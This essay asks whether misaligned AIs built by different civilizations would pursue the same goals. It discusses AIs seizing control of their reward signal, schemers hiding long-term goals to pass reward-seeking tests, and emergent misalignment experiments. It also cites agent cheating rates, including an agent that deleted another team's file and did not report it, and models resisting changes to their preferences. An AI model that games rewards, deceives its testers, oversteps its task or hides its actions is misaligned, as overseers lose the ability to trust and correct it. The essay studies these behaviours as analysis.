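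Soares and Bensinger nevertheless expect a misaligned AI to create a simpler and more uniform future than evolved aliens would. They imagine space filled with copies of some tiny molecular shape. Their main reason is that evolution and AI development select for different things. Evolution builds creatures that persist and multiply, and in social species this can produce concern for others as a by-product. Developers are more likely to select an AI for being good at tasks that seem to require intelligence, and Soares and Bensinger doubt that the by-products would have much in common with human values.

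An AI with complicated goals could still produce a uniform future, because the most efficient way to satisfy those goals may be to make the same thing over and over. But two uniform futures can differ, since each AI might fill its galaxies with a different shape.

Hubinger and colleagues identify another difference between evolution and training, which points the other way. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, so the brain's design is under pressure to be compact. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter directly, so it doesn't create this pressure. This difference alone might lead one to expect evolved creatures to have simpler inborn goals than trained AIs.

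### Reward as the shared goal

Reward itself is the best candidate for a goal that could account for more than half of all failures. Any civilization that trains AI by reward must give the training procedure some signal of how well the AI did. The goal "keep the reward signal high" doesn't refer to the makers or to what they were trying to teach.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued for this in 2022. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an AI as its reward. The AI can't tell whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees, because the two have always matched. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. If that works, the surest way to keep receiving high reward is to control the camera and keep everyone else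 away from it. They argue that a sufficiently advanced AI would do this under certain assumptions, such as that it plans rationally and that such experiments have little downside for it. It could then use almost unlimited energy to make its control slightly more secure. The argument doesn't depend on humans having built the box.

The argument assumes an AI that is already trying to get reward. Turner, who led the work on the theorem about power, objects that training need not produce such an AI. Reward strengthens whatever led to it. If an AI is rewarded for putting trash in a can, it was probably processing information about trash at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to notice trash and pick it up. By the time it understands that someone is pressing a reward button, it may already care about trash. It would then see seizing the button as a bad idea, because doing so would turn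 it into an AI that presses buttons instead of picking up trash. Similarly, evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but few people have that as their main aim.

Turner's argument was about AIs that have learned nothing before reward training begins. Many current AIs first learn from a vast amount of text, so they may already be able to think about reward by then. Turner accepted in 2025 that training could strengthen such thoughts, and that whether it does is an empirical question.

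A more recent paper, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025), allows for both views. It starts from the idea that a motivation gains influence in training if it leads to behavior that causes training to strengthen it. Mallen and Shlegeris consider an AI that writes software and is rewarded for passing tests and for the approval of a second AI that judges its work. This AI could earn the maximum reward because it wants reward, or because it wants paperclips in the distant future and knows that high reward will help it survive training. It could also have several separate motives, such as liking to pass tests and liking to please the judge, that together happen to cover everything that is rewarded.

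Reward totals alone can't separate these AIs, so other factors must determine which kind training produces. Wanting reward is a single motive that works in every task, which may make it simpler than a patchwork of motives. Long-term goals have the advantage that many different ones would lead an AI to play along with training. A patchwork may be faster, since the AI doesn't have to reason from a distant aim to the next line of code. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect dangerous AIs to fit their training perfectly anyway, because developers won't have trained them hard enough.

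Developers can also test for reward-seeking by openly offering an AI high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that cares only about reward will take the offer, and if developers then discard it or change the training, they select against reward-seekers. An AI with a hidden long-term goal has good reason to refuse the offer, so it can pass the test. A civilization that tested its AIs carefully might therefore produce fewer reward-seekers than one that didn't.

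Reward-seekers may also be less likely to take over than schemers. In a discussion of the post, its author suggests that reward-seekers' wants would probably be more limited in scope and time, and considers schemers far more dangerous. As an invented example, suppose that half of all failures are reward-seekers and half are schemers with scattered goals. Two independent failures would both be reward-seekers 25% of the time. If a reward-seeker had a 10% chance of taking over and a schemer had a 90% chance, only one takeover in ten would be by a reward-seeker, and two independent takeovers would both be by reward-seekers only 1% of the time. A goal that is common among failures could therefore be rare among the failures that reach other galaxies.

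Two reward-seekers would not want quite the same thing, because each wants its own reward signal to be high and gains nothing when a distant AI's signal goes up. They would still have reason to fight over a star, even though their goals have the same form. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, can be satisfied with paperclips that someone else made.

An AI's motivations might also change after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, acknowledges that the account leaves out how reflection and deliberation would affect an AI's motivations. Reflection could make different AIs more alike, for example if many of them simplified a confused mix of motivations in similar ways. It could equally magnify small differences between them.

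### Simple by whose concepts?

The simplicity argument has a further problem for goals other than reward, because the length of a goal's description depends on the language used. Carlsmith notes that humans find "threat" a simple concept but not "hydrogen", probably because threats mattered much more to their ancestors. A species that evolved in different conditions, or an AI that learned different tasks, might find other concepts simple.

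Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it first receives a translation program of fixed length, so switching languages changes the length of every description by at most a constant. As the data get longer, this constant becomes negligible relative to the total. But Sterkenburg points out that for fixed data, the difference in length can be "literally anything", depending on which two computers one chooses. Goals are fixed and may be short, so the difference may matter for them. If a goal takes 5 binary digits to specify in one AI's concepts and 25 in another's, its probability under Solomonoff's construction could fall from about 1 in 32 to about 1 in 33 million.

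Even a small disagreement about which goals are simple can greatly reduce the chance of a match. In the earlier example, the simplest goal has a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Suppose the simplest goal for Earth's AI is the tenth simplest for the alien AI, and vice versa, while they rank all other goals the same. The chance that they share a goal then drops from 33% to about 8%.

The strongest reply is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It holds that very different minds would arrive at many of the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Most details of a system have no noticeable effect far away, so a mind making predictions needs only a summary of the few that do. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but temperature, volume and the amount of gas are enough to predict the pressure on the walls.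 Alien physicists and their AIs would need these concepts as much as human physicists do.

The hypothesis is plausible for concepts like temperature and hydrogen, but less obviously true of concepts like honesty or approval, which may depend on the kind of social life a species has. Where it holds, it would also make some of the makers' intended goals easier to learn. Mallen and Shlegeris mention this as one reason training might produce the motivations developers want.

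Two AIs could also have the same concepts without having the same goals. If they shared all of Carlsmith's 2<sup>50</sup> concepts and each concept were equally easy to turn into a goal, each AI would be equally likely to pick any of them, and the chance that both picked the same one would be about one in a quadrillion. The simplicity argument therefore also requires that the same concepts be easiest to turn into goals for both AIs.

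The goals that failed training produces may depend on what the AIs learn first. Current AIs first learn from a vast amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that this makes human concepts such as helpfulness and honesty more likely to shape their motivations, though an AI can understand a concept without caring about it. An AI that first learned from the records of a hive-dwelling species would start with that species' concepts, and the goals it could most easily acquire might be quite different.

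## What a misaligned AI keeps of the civilization that made it

A misaligned AI's imprint is whatever it keeps of its makers' concepts, values or data. If imprints are strong, a misaligned AI from Earth would be partly human and one built by a hive-dwelling species would be partly hive-like, so the same-odds assumption would fail.

Barnett argued in 2024 that human data is full of ideas about what is worth having, and that these ideas would probably play a large part in forming an AI's preferences. A misaligned AI would then want things similar, but not identical, to what people want. Barnett accepts that an AI could learn human concepts without adopting human preferences, but sees little reason to expect an AI to want anything as arbitrary as paperclips.

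Greenblatt disagreed in the discussion that followed, and expects current training to give AIs values that are messed up, complex and specific, so they might not care about things people care about. Greenblatt also thinks they will probably want to cause certain outcomes in the world rather than have experiences of their own. Greenblatt summarized these views without giving the full argument for them.

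Both could be right about the same AI. Paul Christiano once compared future AIs to corporations rather than children, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing something like profit. That AI would carry an obvious human imprint, since it got its idea of profit from humans, but it would care about almost nothing that most humans care about.

### Copied values and redrawn values

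Another participant in the discussion used a toy model to show how much can be lost even if an AI keeps all of its makers' moral concepts. Suppose these concepts can express a million values, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. An aligned AI gives each of the thousand equal weight, so yours gets 1/1,000. A misaligned AI draws a new set at random from the million. Your value probably isn't in that set, and its expected weight is 1/1,000,000.

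The model can easily be extended to an alien AI, which gives your value zero weight if its concepts can't express that value at all. The expected weight on your value falls by 0.000999 from an aligned AI to a misaligned AI from Earth, and by another 0.000001 from there to the alien AI. A misaligned AI does therefore keep something of the civilization that made it, but misalignment itself accounts for 99.9% of the total loss.

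The result depends on the misaligned AI drawing its values independently of humanity's. Barnett's argument suggests that it would copy some human values, because values that many people hold appear often in what people write. If it put half its weight on values copied from humanity's thousand, yours would get about 1/2,000 of the total. You would then lose as much from replacing this AI with an alien one as you lost from the alignment failure. So the objection requires the AI to keep some human values, and the substitution claim is only slightly weakened if it keeps human concepts alone.

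### How human characters get into an AI

Language models, the AIs behind chatbots, begin by learning to predict text, a stage called pretraining. To do this well, a model has to predict what many different people would say. In a later stage, post-training, developers turn the model into a helpful assistant.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them. Talking to an AI assistant would then be a bit like talking to a character in a story that the model is writing. Anthropic's short introduction to the idea, also titled *The persona selection model*, gives the example of the company's assistant Claude telling employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claude has never worn clothes, so the outfit presumably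 came from human writing.

Several experiments fit this picture. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used simple classifiers to detect emotional content from a model's internal activity. The classifiers worked as well on models that had only been pretrained as on finished assistants. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models further on stories about human characters, and the characters' traits could carry over to the assistant even though the stories gave no direct evidence of what the assistant was like. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped the characters that models can play. In several models, the main dimension of difference between characters correlated with how much they resembled the default assistant.

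An assistant with human origins may not have sensible human values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that if post-training builds the assistant out of fragments of many speakers, it inherits whatever values those fragments contain, and the combination may value things nobody intended. Barnett could point out that all the fragments are human, while Greenblatt could point out that no human was ever assembled from fragments of many people.

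### What narrow bad training brings out

The substitution claim requires the imprint to survive a failure of alignment, but these findings are about assistants that mostly behave well. The closest evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes their experiment. The researchers trained an aligned language model further on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

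The content of the model's answers matters more here than their frequency. The answers involved dictators and crimes, which are human examples of evil. The model behaved like a human idea of a bad character rather than pursuing some simple molecular shape. A model trained on the records of a hive-dwelling species might have generated praise for workers who abandon the hive.

Nadaf considers two explanations. The first is that the model treats the bad code as evidence about whoever wrote it. Someone who writes insecure code without saying so is probably careless or malicious, and a model that starts playing such a person will do so on every topic. The second is that training on the code changes parameters that happen to affect other behavior too. The imprint argument fits the first explanation much better, because under that explanation the model already has the bad character and the code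 only brings it out.

To test this, Nadaf looked for the character in a model before any bad training. The model processed the same text twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, so any difference in its internal activity had to come from the description. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, overlapped far more than chance would predict. Nadaf then trained the model on bad data while blocking this pattern of activity, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model, without any bad training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

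This is good but incomplete evidence that the bad character was there beforehand. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the pattern may do more than represent a character. Because the model had already been through post-training, Nadaf leaves open where the pattern came from. The contrast with the security course also did not reappear in this model's answers. Versions trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the educational code.

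A chatbot that gives nasty answers is also very different from an AI that takes over its planet. Emergent misalignment shows that one kind of misalignment leaves an AI recognizably human. But an AI that learned to pursue a proxy goal, or to behave well until it could seize power, might be misaligned in a way that has much less to do with human characters.

### Whether spoiled models go wrong in the same way

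If different kinds of bad training lead to the same internal change, that might seem to support convergence. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, report that Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar "directions" associated with misalignment in separately trained models. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a particular way for those numbers to shift together. Soligo's group could use these directions to suppress misaligned behavior across models.

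Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the same components were responsible. They trained three copies of one small model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads (components that move information between words) by how far each pushed the model in its misaligned direction. Three heads made the top five in all three copies. Three lists of five heads chosen at random would share about 0.001 heads on average.

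The shared heads also had similar effects. The researchers could swap their outputs between copies, and the replacements restored between 59% and 119% of the original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. When they replaced each copy's top five heads with the original model's versions, misaligned answers became less common:

| Bad training | Before replacement | After replacement |
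|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% |

The rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. A more basic problem is that all three copies started as the same model, with the same heads in the same places and whatever bad characters it had picked up from human writing. They may have gone wrong in similar ways because of that shared start, so the similarity is weak evidence about AIs from different civilizations.

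### Preferences that grow alike with scale

Models that did not begin as copies of one another also have similar preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in different orders, then gave each outcome a score for each model, fitted so that the model tended to choose the outcome with the higher score. The scores fitted larger models' choices better, and larger models' scores were more like one another's. The pattern held across different families of models.

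There are at least three possible explanations for this. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that larger models grow alike because they learned from overlapping data. If so, an alien AI that learned from different data would not share the likeness. A second possibility is that more capable minds tend toward the same values whatever they learned from, in which case alien AIs might have those values too. The third is that small models answer less consistently, and inconsistent answers make any two models look different. If two models have identical preferences but half the variation in each one's measured scores is noise, their scores will have a correlation of only 0.5. If noise makes up only a tenth of the variation, the correlation rises to 0.9, although neither model's preferences have changed.

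The data explanation seems likelier than the one about capable minds, because some of the preferences look so local. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it's hard to imagine every advanced mind in the universe arriving at that preference. The model also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Both preferences fit Greenblatt's view, since they are specific, odd, and not what the developers wanted, even though the model presumably put them together from human material.

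### Different results on one planet

AI models from one planet can behave very differently from each other. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

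Models from the same company also differ. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Earlier tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller spread. AISI counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the scope of a cybersecurity task or broke an explicit rule. According to 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of tests. AISI attributed much of this behavior to specific training techniques, not just to the models' capabilities.

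If developers who hire from the same universities and train on much the same internet can produce models whose cheating rates differ nearly eighty-fold, small differences in training clearly matter. That counts against the idea that training leads all developers to the same result. But cheating is behavior, and two agents that cheat equally often may have quite different goals. A wide spread on Earth also doesn't rule out that alien civilizations have the same odds of each result, since their developers might get the same spread.

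### Why Earth's models can't settle the question

Every model in these studies comes from one civilization. The problem is easiest to see if some feature of an AI's goals can have a score, such as how much it cares about other minds. Write the score of AI number j from civilization i as

$$G_{ij} = \mu + C_i + E_{ij}$$

Here μ is the average over all civilizations, C is what AIs from one civilization have in common because of its data and methods, and E is what varies from one AI to the next. If these parts are independent, the average squared difference between two AIs is

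$$\text{same civilization: } 2\,\mathrm{Var}(E) \qquad \text{different civilizations: } 2\,\mathrm{Var}(C) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(E)$$

Tests on Earth can measure the variation in E but not in C, because everyone on Earth has the same C. Testing a thousand more models would not help, just as measuring a thousand Norwegians would not show how much average height varies between countries. Nobody can observe whether C is the same for every civilization, as the same-odds assumption requires.

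Similarity between Earth's models is therefore very weak evidence about alien ones. It could come from physics and mathematics, which the aliens share, or from the internet, which they don't. Earth's AIs can also become alike through contact. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that agents that rarely cheated alone usually copied a teammate's cheat. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Such copying could make AIs on the same planet more alike, but not AIs from independent civilizations.

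Differences are more informative. If E varies a lot, who made an AI may explain only a small part of how it turns out. If the variance of E were nine times that of C, for example, knowing which planet an AI came from would remove only a tenth of the uncertainty about its score. Someone choosing between misaligned AIs from two planets would still want to know which planet had the better average, but the two ranges of scores would mostly overlap.

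### What a better test would look like

The most direct way to test what an AI keeps of the civilization that made it would be to train AIs without human data. Some AIs already learn board games this way, only by playing against themselves, but they have little chance to learn any goal except winning. A useful test would need environments rich enough for an AI to learn several different goals from the same training.

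Researchers could simulate two worlds, one where the inhabitants pool their food and one where each guards a territory. They would train one AI on the records from each world, and first train both to serve their own world's inhabitants. Then they would make copies of both misaligned by the same method, for instance by training them on examples of sabotaged tools, much as Betley's group used insecure code.

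If the substitution claim is right, the two spoiled AIs in this experiment should be more alike than the two unspoiled ones. If the imprint argument is right, they would differ about as much as the unspoiled ones. The spoiled AI from the first world might hoard food, for example, while the one from the second trespasses. Since the two AIs would have no language in common, researchers would have to give both the same set of materials and compare what they did with them.

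An easier experiment would use real text. Researchers could remove every mention of villains, crimes and dictators from a model's pretraining data and then train it on insecure code. If it still became broadly hostile, the hostility would have to come from something more general than human stories about bad people. Training one model only on Chinese text and another only on English text would be easier still, but both would learn from human writing, much of it about the same events.

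None of these experiments would fully remove the makers' influence. Humans would choose the simulated physics, the learning procedure and how to spoil the AIs. If the spoiled AIs differed, that would be fairly strong evidence against convergence, because they would differ despite having the same designers. If they were alike, that might be because they had the same designers.

### Whether the imprint would last

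Even a strong imprint from its civilization matters little if the AI loses it before reaching other galaxies. An AI that takes over its planet might redesign itself many times before then, and the imprint would last only if each version passed its goals to the next.

There is reason to expect the imprint to last, because an AI would tend to preserve its goals, including any it got from its makers. Mazeika and colleagues found a possible early sign of this. They presented models with hypothetical futures in which the model's own preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their stronger preferences. But the researchers say these answers do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

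An AI that wants to preserve its goal may still fail to pass it on to a smarter successor, just as its makers failed to align it. If each version keeps 99% of the civilization's imprint, 37% is left after a hundred versions and about 0.004% after a thousand. But smarter AIs should be better at preserving their goals. If the first version loses 10% and each later version loses half the percentage lost by the one before, about 81% survives however many versions follow. The imprint's long-term survival therefore depends on whether the AIs get better at copying their goals faster than the errors add up.

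Training by trial and error could remove the makers' imprint earlier, while they are still in charge. Developers reward an AI for solving problems in mathematics, programming or engineering, and alien developers would probably reward theirs for solving many of the same ones. If this training goes on long enough, the text the AI first learned from may hardly matter. Carlsmith's hydrogen maximizer is an extreme case, in which selection is so strong that the AI's starting point has no effect on its final goal.

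Turner's point that reward strengthens whatever led to it supports the opposite answer. A model that has read a lot of human writing will start with mostly human thoughts. If it solves its first problems by imitating a conscientious engineer, training will strengthen that character, which might become stranger over time without being replaced. An alien model could solve the same problems by imitating a loyal member of the hive, and end up equally skilled but with different motives.

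Which answer is right probably depends on when the AI becomes able to protect its goals. If that happens soon after pretraining, the AI would preserve much of its civilization's influence on those goals. If it happens only after years of trial and error on problems that every technological civilization has to solve, little of that influence may remain.

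## Whether aligned outcomes differ as much as their makers do

An aligned AI is designed to keep its makers' values, so aligned futures can differ as much as what their makers would want on reflection. If every species able to build superintelligence would want much the same things on reflection, aligned futures will be alike too. The substitution claim could still be right about misaligned AIs, but it would no longer distinguish them from aligned ones.

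### How much a small difference could matter

In *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality. The essay imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another wants the right feelings but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels it has helped a friend when it has none. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks losing any one of these values would ruin the future, though losing some others would not.

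Yudkowsky argues that most goal-directed minds would explore only as long as it was useful and then repeat the best option they had found, whereas humans want novelty for its own sake. So, in his view, a mind could succeed without getting bored, even though exploring is useful.

In these examples, values multiply rather than add. Suppose a good future needs ten things, and an alien species has an 80% chance of caring about each, independently of the others. If each contributes a tenth of the value, an AI aligned with that species produces 80% of the possible value on average. If missing any one of them reduces the total to zero, the average is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%.

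Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) examines a more general argument for fragility. Two sets of values may agree about nearly every choice people normally face and still disagree about which of all possible futures is best. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares this to rail lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. From Balboa Park to West Oakland it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes, but after that one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, which are far apart. A superintelligent AI would likewise go beyond the choices on which the two sets of values agree and pursue the future its own values rank best.

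Strong optimization does not always have this effect. Suppose two species score every possible future, one giving it a score T and the other a score P. Both scores follow bell curves with an average of 0 and the same spread, and their correlation is ρ. In the standard two-variable version of the bell curve,

$$E[T \mid P = p] = \rho\,p$$

With a correlation of 0.9, an AI that searched a trillion futures for the highest P would find one with, on average, 90% of the T that a direct search for T would find. The average loss stays at 10% however hard the AI searches. Values are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense only if the correlation breaks down among extreme futures. Carlsmith notes that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why this would happen.

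### Kindness as an accident of history

In *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines humans meeting two alien species. The opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, describes how one of them evolved. Its ancestors had hundreds of young at a time and began farming when they were about as smart as chimpanzees. Each tribe kept its young in a shared pen and couldn't feed them all. Parents benefited from adding more children to the pen, but the tribe did better if the adults ate most of them, so it punished anyone who spared a child. Evolution later reused the emotions behind this rule for honor and friendship, and the species' word for "good" means eating children.

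By the time humans meet them, these aliens have science, art and world peace. They could use technology to have only one child each but choose not to. The children they eat can talk, and they scream. The other species, the Super Happy People, wants to eliminate suffering and would alter human minds to do it.

The story illustrates how the same pressure to cooperate could produce moralities that horrify each other, though fiction is not evidence about real aliens. An AI aligned with the aliens that the humans call Babyeaters might spread their custom to other galaxies, or the Babyeaters might abandon it after enough reflection. One character doubts that persuasion would help, because the aliens have no concept of forgiveness and would exterminate themselves if they believed they had done wrong.

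Soares made a related argument in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). Kindness helped human ancestors form alliances, but a species could also form them by building a reputation for honesty or by having minds that others can easily read. Even a species that evolved to care about its allies' goals could differ from humans in how much it cared, how long its patience lasted and how it guarded against fakers. Soares thinks these differences could easily add up to something humans wouldn't recognize as kindness.

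Reflection could then magnify the differences. Soares describes a person who enjoys being snide about a rival group but has a slight doubt about it, and who eventually stops being snide even though the pleasure was stronger than the doubt. A mind that resolved its conflicts a little differently might have dropped the doubt instead.

One of Soares's arguments about AIs applies much better to them than to aliens. Humans probably understand other people with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, which may be why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI with a very different design might not use the same machinery for both. But doing so would work for any species whose members have similar brains, so evolved aliens may well feel empathy for their own kind, though they might not extend it to anyone else.

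### Whether humans would agree with each other

The same worries apply within a species. Bostrom points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because people are used to comparing humans with other humans. Among all possible minds, theirs are very similar, and their brains are nearly identical. If values are fragile, though, AIs aligned with two such similar minds may still produce very different futures.

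Carlsmith observes that some of his friends, who don't mind endless repetition or happiness without contact with reality, would be content with some of the futures Yudkowsky considers ruined. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, often have similar backgrounds and ways of thinking. But with enough power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians might also disagree about which kind of pleasure is best.

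Carlsmith expects that a great many people would create far better futures than a paperclip maximizer would, and doesn't conclude that humans are paperclip maximizers to one another. But the general argument for fragility sets no limit on how small a difference in values can be and still matter. Anyone who uses it against AIs or aliens but still trusts other humans must assume that humans would come to agree on reflection. Carlsmith considers this assumption convenient and so far undefended.

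If it is false, there may be no single answer to what humanity would want on reflection. Two groups on Earth could each align an AI with their own values and produce futures as different as those of two planets. Aligned outcomes would still vary, as the substitution claim requires, but they would depend on which members of a civilization the AI served as well as which civilization built it.

### Seven contests

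Riché's 2025 case for similarity also focuses on the few individuals who control a civilization's AI. Riché calls them "shapers" and defines them as the smallest group whose traits would have 80% of the predictive power of the whole civilization's traits. On Earth, this group might be ten people or ten thousand. Riché argues that shapers everywhere have won seven contests, each of which narrows the range of values and abilities they can have.

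The first contest is between forms of life with different biochemistries. How quickly a form of life produces space-faring civilizations depends on many uncertain factors multiplied together, so one form could easily be thousands of times faster than the next. The fastest would take most of the space before the others arrived. Riché expects this to be life based on carbon and water, which are made of some of the most common elements. The next contest is between planets. Small planets tend to cool too fast and lose their air, while very large ones may have opaque atmospheres and gravity too strong for big animals. On a suitable planet, the first species to develop the necessary intelligence takes over. Riché expects it to be a social, land-dwelling predator with a large brain and a culture that accumulates knowledge.

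The remaining four contests take place within that species. Regions with good farmland, energy and waterways outcompete others, though Riché thinks this filter may be weaker than the rest. The winning states favor science and economic freedom, and the winning companies sell digital products at enormous scale and can afford to build AI. Individuals then compete for influence over the first superintelligent AIs. Riché expects the winners to be politically or economically powerful people who probably seek power or status, along with exceptionally able technical staff. Some civilizations may also fail along the way, for example because they cooperate too poorly to avoid nuclear war, but Riché considers this a much weaker filter than the contests.

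All this would make shapers alike in their abilities. Whether it makes them alike in their values depends on how closely the two are linked. Let V be some value that differs between species, such as how much they care about outsiders, and suppose seven independent traits each have a correlation of r with V. If the contests fix all seven traits completely, the variation that remains in a simple linear model is

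$$\mathrm{Var}(V \mid \text{seven traits}) = (1 - 7r^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(V)$$

When r is 0.3, the contests remove 63% of the variation, so even weak links can have a large combined effect. The contests remove only 7% when r is 0.1.

Nobody knows the real correlations, and some are probably close to zero. The size of a planet, for example, seems unlikely to affect whether its inhabitants value novelty for its own sake. Sociability seems more relevant, since a solitary species would struggle to build a chip factory. The evidence for the last four contests comes mostly from Earth's history, which is a sample of one. Riché's examples of shapers on Earth include both the AI safety community and a movement to accelerate AI, which want very different things despite having come through the same seven contests.

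Riché, who leaves out the counterarguments, concludes that humans don't know enough to expect an alien civilization's future to be better or worse than their own, so they should give both the same expected value. This conclusion is fairly modest, and Riché does not claim that aliens share human values. It applies the same-odds assumption to civilizations instead of misaligned AIs, so the actual futures could still differ enormously. The conclusion also assumes an impartial standard. Someone who judges futures by human values has at least one reason to expect more from humans, which is that the standard came from them.

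### What evolution and economics have in common everywhere

The usual reason for expecting aliens to be familiar is convergent evolution, in which unrelated species independently evolve similar features. *Alien Axiology*, an online essay, notes that eyes have evolved independently more than a hundred times on Earth. It argues that cooperation is similar, because species tend to become more social as they become more intelligent and spread to more environments. But *Imagining the Alien* (2026) points out that species on Earth converged in a shared environment, which must have contributed a lot to their similarities. Eyes are also useful for pursuing almost any goal, so they resemble instrumental goals more than final ones.

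*Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* (2006), by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, offers a better argument for cooperation. It describes five ways natural selection can favor helping others. Let c be the fitness the helper loses and b the fitness the recipient gains.

| Route | How helping pays | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatives carry the helper's genes | b/c > 1/r, where r is relatedness |
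| Direct reciprocity | The recipient returns the favor | b/c > 1/w, where w is the chance of another meeting |
| Indirect reciprocity | The helper gains a good reputation | b/c > 1/q, where q is the chance of knowing someone's reputation |
| Network reciprocity | Helpers cluster together | b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbors |
| Group selection | Groups of helpers outgrow other groups | b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m the number of groups |

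These conditions aren't specific to Earth, but the quantities in them depend on a species' biology. Human siblings share half their genes, so kin selection favors helping a sibling only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Members of a hive of clones share all their genes, so any help that does more good than harm will spread. The hive could become perfectly cooperative through kin selection alone, without evolving gratitude, a sense of fairness or any interest in strangers.

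Economic pressures may also make civilizations more alike. In Riché's examples, free-riding makes it useful to punish people who don't contribute, and delegation makes it useful to value honesty, because the person doing a job knows more about it than the person who assigned it. Any civilization that builds chip factories has to deal with both. Evolution can also turn means into ends, as it did when it made eating pleasant. Riché therefore expects aliens to enjoy what helped their ancestors reproduce and to suffer from injury or hunger.

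Much of this agreement might disappear once people are well off. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and a colleague at the research organization Forethought, observes that people with very different worldviews value health, wealth and autonomy, partly because these are useful for almost anything. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to what they want for its own sake. Someone who values pleasure might then choose a state of undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left, and someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfying preferences would see little value in that state.

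*Against Coercion* (2026) extends the argument from cooperation to AI, suggesting that any sufficiently intelligent social being is likely to adopt certain norms if it lives among other agents and cooperation still benefits everyone. These conditions don't hold for an AI that has taken over its planet and has no equals nearby. *Alien Axiology* replies that such an AI should still restrain itself, because a stronger AI may arrive and treat it as it treated others. This reply seems weak, since the stronger AI may not care how the weaker one behaved.

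### Convergence through reflection

Species that evolved very different values might still reason their way to the same ones. Forethought, though, compares moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten meters will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, slight differences in direction will leave them far apart.

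The picture has a surprising consequence if the walk is completely random. Suppose two thinkers start a distance D<sub>0</sub> apart and each takes n independent steps of length s. The average squared distance between them is then

$$D_0^2 + 2ns^2$$

If two humans start one step apart, a human and an alien start a hundred steps apart, and each takes a million random steps, the two humans typically end up about 1,414 steps apart and the human and the alien about 1,418. Aligned futures would then differ enormously, but their makers' species would hardly affect how much. If each step instead closed 1% of the gap between thinkers, the human and the alien would be less than a hundredth of a step apart after a thousand steps.

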